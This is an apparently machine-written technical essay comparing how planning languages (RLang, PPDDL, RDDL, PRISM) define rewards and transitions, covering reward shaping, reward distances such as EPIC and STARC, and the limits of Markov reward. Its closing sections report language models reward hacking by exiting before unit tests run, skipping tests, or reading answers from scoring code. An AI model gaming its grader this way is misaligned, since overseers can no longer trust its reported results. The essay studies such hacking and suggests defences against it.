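The most varied results come from a general rule and an exception, such as the rusty door in the PRISM section. The general rule gives a push a 0.8 chance of success, the exception gives it 0.5, and both conditions hold for a rusty door:

| How the author writes the two rules | Chance that one push opens a rusty door |
|---|---|
| RLang, two branches of one `if` block | 0.8 |
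| RLang, two separate effects | none, because the probabilities total 1.3 |
| PPDDL, two conditional effects | 0.9 |
| RDDL, `if` and `else if` | 0.8 |
| PRISM, `mdp` | 0.8 or 0.5, as the agent chooses |
| PRISM, `dtmc` | 0.65 |

None of these encodings gives a rusty door the intended 0.5 probability of opening. PPDDL applies both effects independently, so a rusty door stays shut only if both fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It therefore opens with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 for a door without rust. Putting the exception for rusty doors before the general rule corrects the RDDL rule and the single RLang block. In PPDDL and PRISM, and with separate RLang effects, the general rule has to exclude rusty doors.

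The `dtmc` figure is the average of 0.8 and 0.5. When two guards overlap in a Markov chain, PRISM picks uniformly, as Dave Parker, one of its developers, confirmed in reply to Egolf's question to the PRISM user group (*Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*, 2024).

In an `mdp` file, overlap can turn chance into choice. PRISM's manual demonstrates this by replacing one command, which stays put with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2, with two commands that each have a certain outcome. An author who knows only that a push sometimes works might write the door in the same form:

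```
[push] d=0 -> (d'=1);
[push] d=0 -> true;
```

The author means that either outcome can happen. PRISM instead lets the policy choose the outcome, so the highest probability of opening the door within two pushes is 1. A planner that maximises success will always pick the favourable command, but no agent can carry out that policy, because an agent can't decide that its push will work. If the file began with `dtmc`, the probability would be 0.75, and PRISM would print a warning, since overlap in a Markov chain is often a mistake. In an MDP, however, overlap is also the normal way to offer the agent a choice.

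Asking for the lowest probability gives 0, but it doesn't solve the problem, because in a model with real decisions the same query would also make the agent decide as badly as possible. `Pmaxmin` avoids this by letting the agent choose the action and the opponent choose the probabilities. To use it, the author has to write the uncertain outcomes as intervals within one command.

### Two rewards for one step

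The languages mostly agree on how to treat overlapping rewards. If two colleagues each write a reward of 1 for opening the door, RLang, PPDDL and PRISM add them to give 2. The exception is that PRISM doesn't add rewards written in separately named structures. RDDL has a single reward formula, so the duplicate would have to appear in it as `opens + opens`, where a reader is more likely to notice it.

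### Which defaults suit which purpose

| Case | RLang | PPDDL | RDDL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing probability | unknown | no change | false, with `Bernoulli` | error |
| Unmentioned variable | unknown | no change | not allowed | no change |
| Contradictory effects | not well-defined | invalid action | the author must rank them | a choice, if in separate commands |
| Overlapping conditions | first branch, or a sum across effects | both apply | first branch | a choice in an `mdp`, equal chances in a `dtmc` |
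| Two rewards | added | added | one formula only | added within a structure |

RLang's defaults suit advice to a learner, because the learner can discover from experience what happens in the remaining 0.2 of probability, whereas it would have to unlearn a false assumption of "no change". The defaults work only if the learning algorithm treats "unknown" differently from zero.

A benchmark needs a single MDP so that everyone solves the same problem. A file in either PPDDL or RDDL defines one. RDDL is the safer choice because the person writing the file must state what PPDDL leaves to default rules, and because the file also fixes the horizon and discount factor. PPDDL files are shorter when each action changes only a few state variables.

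For verification, an error is the best response to a missing probability, because a proof that relied on an invented value such as 0.2 would apply to a different system. PRISM is less strict about overlapping commands in an `mdp`, so anyone verifying a system should check for states where overlapping commands share an action name.

These differences also make it risky to translate a file line by line. Copying the PPDDL push into RLang changes the answer from 0.96 to anything between 0.8 and 1, and copying it into PRISM produces an error. A translator has to write out the source language's defaults first. All four languages give 0.96 once the sentence reads "push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it closed".

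## What a formal specification lets a reader check about the objective

Once the author of the door task has written out every default, everyone agrees on what the file means, but a real door may not open four times in five, and nobody may want it open. Checking an objective involves four separate questions:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the text well-defined? | A parser for some conditions, a search of the reachable states for others |
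| Does it match the real environment? | Comparison with data, but only for situations that someone has tried |
| Which behaviour does it make optimal? | A planner or model checker, if the task is small enough |
| Is that behaviour what people want? | People |

Software can help with the last question if someone writes down what they want as another formal statement, such as a limit on how many doors the agent may break. People then have to judge whether that statement matches their intent.

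### The reward for picking up a passenger

In Taxi, an agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off at one of four destinations. Here is the central part of the RLang program that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues print for it, with shorter names:

```
if on_passenger and A == pick_up:
    in_taxi' -> True
if in_taxi and A == drop_off:
    in_taxi' -> False
    if on_destination:
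        Reward 20
    else:
        Reward -10
elif A == pick_up or A == drop_off:
    Reward -10
else:
    Reward -1
```

The `elif` belongs to the drop-off condition, because the inner `if` already has an `else`. Suppose the taxi is at the passenger's square and picks them up. The first statement correctly predicts that the passenger will be in the taxi. In the second statement, the drop-off test fails, so the `elif` is checked next. The action is `pick_up`, so the reward is −10.

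The prose description by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues implies that a correct pickup earns −1, like any ordinary step. Gymnasium's documentation gives the same rewards for the standard version of the task: 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and −1 for everything else. The program's author probably meant the `elif` to catch only illegal attempts.

Suppose the taxi makes n moves between picking the passenger up and dropping them off. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the return from the pickup onward is −20 + 38 × 0.95ⁿ if the reward for the pickup is −1, and 9 less if it is −10. An agent that drives around forever without picking anyone up has a return of −1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20.

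| Moves with the passenger | Return if pickup gives −1 | Return if pickup gives −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.95 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 5.21 | −3.79 |
| 28 | −10.96 | −19.96 |
| 29 | −11.41 | −20.41 |

Under the intended reward, delivering the passenger is better than driving forever, however long the trip, but under the printed reward, a taxi that needs 29 moves or more should leave the passenger at the kerb. The mistake doesn't change the best policy on the standard 5 × 5 map, because no two of the four stops are more than 8 moves apart. If someone reused the program for a larger city, the best policy could be to leave passengers behind when the trip is long.

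The RLang program also has no rule for ending the episode, which according to Farama ends when the taxi drops the passenger off. If the passenger stays beside the taxi, the agent can therefore pick them up again for −10 and drop them off again for 20. In the model that the program defines, repeating this forever earns more reward than stopping after the delivery. Correcting the pickup reward to −1 would increase the reward from each repetition.

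The text breaks none of RLang's rules for a well-defined reward, so a parser would report no error. One real pickup would reveal the −10, since the reward isn't random. Running a planner would reveal the loop, but only if someone looked at the plan. To repair the pickup, the author would have to add `Reward -1` to the first branch and change the second `if` to `elif`. With only the second edit, a correct pickup would have no stated reward. The author would also have to mark delivery as the end of the task.

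### When two rewards mean the same thing

On the small map, the printed and intended rewards have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. An agent that picks up the passenger and wanders for 30 moves before delivering them has a return of −11.8 under the intended reward, which is better than the −20 for driving forever. Under the printed reward its return is −20.8, which is worse. For a learner that has so far found only inefficient routes like this one, whether it is better to pick anyone up therefore depends on which reward it is given.

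Some changes preserve the whole ranking, as doubling the reward and potential-based shaping did for the door in the first section. Shaping works because the terms it adds, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step, cancel. Over an endless run starting in s₀, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, they sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does.

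*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some MDP, unless further assumptions rule that MDP out. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle that received a reward for progress towards a goal and rode in circles. Potential-based shaping would have included a matching penalty for riding away from the goal.

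The extra −9 for a pickup is not shaping. When the taxi drives into a wall, the state stays the same and the extra reward is 0, so 0.95Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 and Φ(s) = 0. This holds beside a wall whether the passenger is waiting or aboard, so shaping would add 0 for a pickup there, not −9. To make the −9 harmless, the program would also have to add about 0.47 for each further step with the passenger aboard and 9.47 on delivery. Over a trip of four moves, these amounts, once discounted, cancel the penalty exactly.

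The converse concerns every possible environment, so a particular change can still be harmless in a particular task. The −9 doesn't change the best policy on the small map, and neither does a larger penalty for an illegal drop-off. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. To use this larger set, a reader has to know the transition function as well as the reward.

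### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Exact equivalence is a strict test, so a reader may prefer to know how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one reward table from the other gives only a loose bound on the difference in returns. If two rewards differ by at most ε on every step, their returns differ by at most ε / (1 − γ). For the two Taxi rewards this bound is 9 / 0.05 = 180, but the returns for a trip with one pickup differ by at most 9.

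EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first removes any shaping. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it converts each reward to a standard form and then computes the Pearson distance between the results. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions, drawn independently of what the environment allows. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation. It is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together and 1 for exact opposites, and it ignores scale.

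The shaped door from the first section, with a potential of 5 for the open door and γ = 0.9, shows the effect:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed to closed | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| closed to open | 1 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| open to closed | 0 | −5 | 0.225 |
| open to open | 0 | −0.5 | −0.225 |

The EPIC distance is correctly 0, but the calculation uses a step from open to closed, which never happens in this task. If the reader has only recorded runs and leaves that step out, the averages shift and the distance comes to about 0.07. The same error occurs on a larger scale wherever an agent can move only to neighbouring squares. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* points out that more runs don't help, because the missing transitions are impossible.

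EPIC also ignores the transition function. A reward of 1 for opening the door and a reward of 0.8 for each push at a closed door give the same expected return under every policy, but the EPIC distance between them with these four steps is 0.74.

*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between rewards that takes the transition function into account. Each distance converts both rewards to a standard form, removing shaping and any difference that averages out over next states. It then divides each result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

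A STARC distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the true reward R₁ and the written reward R₂. Suppose the written reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂) × (max J₁ − min J₁),

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. So a small distance guarantees that no such switch loses much. There is a matching lower bound with another constant, L, so a large distance means that some switch really does lose a lot. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives proofs.

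These guarantees are stronger than a comparison of reward tables can offer, but they have practical limits. If U times the distance is more than 1, the upper bound is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than the whole range of returns. All of these measures also need two rewards to compare. They can show that a refactored file still has its old objective, or that a language model's translation matches an expert's, but they can't check a file that is the only formal statement of what its author wants.

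### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a task's author may be able to say which policies are acceptable even though no Markov reward ranks all of those policies above all the others.

Suppose an agent hangs a red or green sign on a factory door at the start of each shift. Morning and evening shifts alternate regardless of what the agent does. The author wants both shifts to use the same colour, and doesn't mind which.

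No reward on the current shift and colour can express this. Because the agent's actions don't affect the shifts, every policy has the same discounted number of mornings, m, and of evenings, e. A policy that hangs colour i in the morning and colour j in the evening therefore has the return

J(i, j) = m × R(morning, i) + e × R(evening, j).

Adding up the returns gives

J(red, red) + J(green, green) = J(red, green) + J(green, red),

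since both sides contain each of the four rewards once. If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no such reward exists, for any discount factor.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite preference, for a different action in each state, and the same equation rules that out too. Their argument is more general and also covers tasks where actions affect the next state. If two policies are both optimal, an agent can follow either one in each state and still be optimal. On a grid, for example, no reward on positions can make "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" the only optimal policies, because any mixture of the four would also be optimal.

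Whether a reward can express the task also depends on whether the author requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns. Suppose only green on both shifts is unacceptable. If the other three policies must have equal returns, the equation implies that green-green has the same return too. If they only need higher returns than green-green, a reward of 1 for each red sign is enough.

A reward's inability to express a preference is sometimes harmless. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they have the same return under every reward, and few specification writers would care which one the agent follows. The preference for matching signs matters more, because anyone watching can see the difference. Adding a memory state that records the morning's colour, as in a reward machine, is an easy way to make this preference expressible.

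An author can use a program to check whether such a remedy is necessary. For a finite environment with known transitions, a policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by the policy's discounted visits to each state and action. The method by Abel and colleagues can therefore write the author's ranking as linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. It only needs to compare the acceptable policies with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. A linear-programming solver then finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

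Checking whether a reward function can express a task takes polynomial time in the size of the input, but the input includes the list of acceptable policies, which can be long. An environment with ten states and three actions per state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies. The answer may also hold only for one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both.

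They also tested how common the problem is. In small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People who specify real tasks don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

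Another of their experiments, closer to a real design problem, uses a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes slip sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent never risks stepping into the fire. When next to it, the agent keeps choosing a move perpendicular to the way forward until a slip carries it forward. A Q-learner trained on a reward built by the linear program learned one of these policies. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

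The original theorem is only that some environments have an inexpressible set of policies. Abel and Ho later restate it too strongly, as a claim about every finite environment. An environment with one state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

### Five axioms for a Markov reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete answer for a different kind of preference. The task's author ranks histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, for every history length beyond some point, the author prefers the lottery that the first policy produces. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories, so the author must be indifferent between them.

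A Markov reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the author prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
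- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for each history, and therefore a reward, since each step can receive the utility it adds to the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened, however. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires

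u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The factory signs violate it. After a green morning, the author prefers a green evening to a red one, but after a red morning, the author prefers the red evening. Since γ(t) can't be negative, no step can reverse a preference.

The discount in this theorem may vary from step to step, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. An RDDL file has one discount factor plus a termination block, so it can express only some of these objectives. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms.

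Hard limits on averages violate the independence axiom. For example, a delivery firm may want to maximize expected profit while keeping expected damage at or below 1. Plan A has an expected profit of 1 and no damage, while plan B has an expected profit of 3 and expected damage of 2. The firm prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If a coin flip instead decides between following a plan and staying in the garage, which brings no profit or damage, the firm prefers the coin flip with B. Its expected damage is 1, which is within the limit, and its expected profit is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the coin flip with A. PRISM can handle such an objective as a query with several parts, but no single reward can reproduce the firm's ranking.

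Risk aversion can break temporal γ-indifference. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. Choosing the opposite is better when the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean, so the agent has to remember the first reward.

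Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a similar conclusion for tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks and tasks they call modal. They derived the conditions under which a single Markov reward can express a task in each class, and found that it can't express most of them. For example, no single reward can express the task of maximising the smaller of two expected returns. Suppose one policy gives returns of 2 and 0 and another gives 0 and 2. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected returns of 1 and 1, which is better than either policy alone because the smaller return is 1 rather than 0. Under a single reward, the coin toss's expected return would be the average of the two policies' returns, so it couldn't be better than both.

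Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "always be able to get back to the charger". The same step through a door may satisfy this task in a building where the door opens from both sides and violate it in one where the door locks behind the agent. A reward function R(s, a, s′) written without knowledge of the building gives the step the same reward in both.

Several rewards together can express objectives that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards characterises it. For the factory signs, let one reward be 1 for red in the morning and −1/γ for red in the evening, and let another be its negative. Starting from a morning, a deterministic policy has both returns at least 0 only if the colours match. A randomised policy can meet this condition without matching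 the colours, because an agent that tosses a separate coin for each shift also has expected returns of 0.

### Agents that exploit a mistaken reward

Even if a reward differs only slightly from the right one, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because each return is a weighted sum of visits to states and actions, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of possible visits. If the two directions differ, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that randomises among all its actions can make that change.

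This shows that an exploitable difference exists, but a learner may not find it and the loss may be small. Readers can look for behaviour like the factory vehicle's emergency stops and the household robot's toaster loop, both described earlier.

Evidence from language models is more direct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was rewarded during training for passing unit tests, small programs that check other programs. The model learned to make the code exit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass, and to raise an exception that skipped the tests.

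METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of general software tasks. When asked to write a fast program, for example, it searched the scoring code's memory for the correct answer and returned it. One possible reason for the gap is that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. A readable objective is easier to check, but it can also make loopholes easier for an agent to find.

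### Graders without a declared state space

Training a language model with a grader still defines a kind of MDP. The state is the text so far, plus the contents of any computer the model can use. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is usually a score at the end. But nobody writes this MDP down; the author instead supplies prompts, software and a grader, much as the Python function in the first section supplied a door.

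Checking whether the specification is well-defined becomes easy but uninformative, because a grader that always returns a number meets most of the conditions. A planner can no longer find the optimal behaviour, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, far more states than PRISM can handle. The number of possible texts also limits the reward distances, because any sample of transcripts covers a tiny part of the possible transitions.

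Leaving out the state space also hides the assumption that the agent can't tamper with its reward. In the RLang program, the taxi can't change the line `Reward 20` because the program's text isn't part of the state. When a grader runs on a computer that the agent controls, the files, clock and test results are part of the state, and the agent's actions can change them. An author who had to list the state variables and write a rule for each, as in RDDL, would at least have to decide whether the agent can alter `tests_passed` without fixing the code.

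Even a grader that the agent can't tamper with may rank policies wrongly. Suppose a task has ten tests and the author wants a program that passes all of them. One policy passes all ten half the time and otherwise passes none, while another always passes exactly six. If the score is 1 for passing all ten and 0 otherwise, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0. If the score is the share of tests passed, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so training would favour the policy that never passes all ten. Partial credit makes learning easier, but unlike shaping, it doesn't cancel out when policies are compared.

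Some of the checks from formal languages carry over. An author can run the grader outside the agent's computer so that the agent cannot change the grader's files. Before training starts, the author can also submit an empty file, a program that exits immediately and a program with hard-coded answers, and confirm that each scores 0. These tests serve the same purpose as invariants in an RDDL simulator and have the same weakness, since they cover only the cheats that somebody has thought of.
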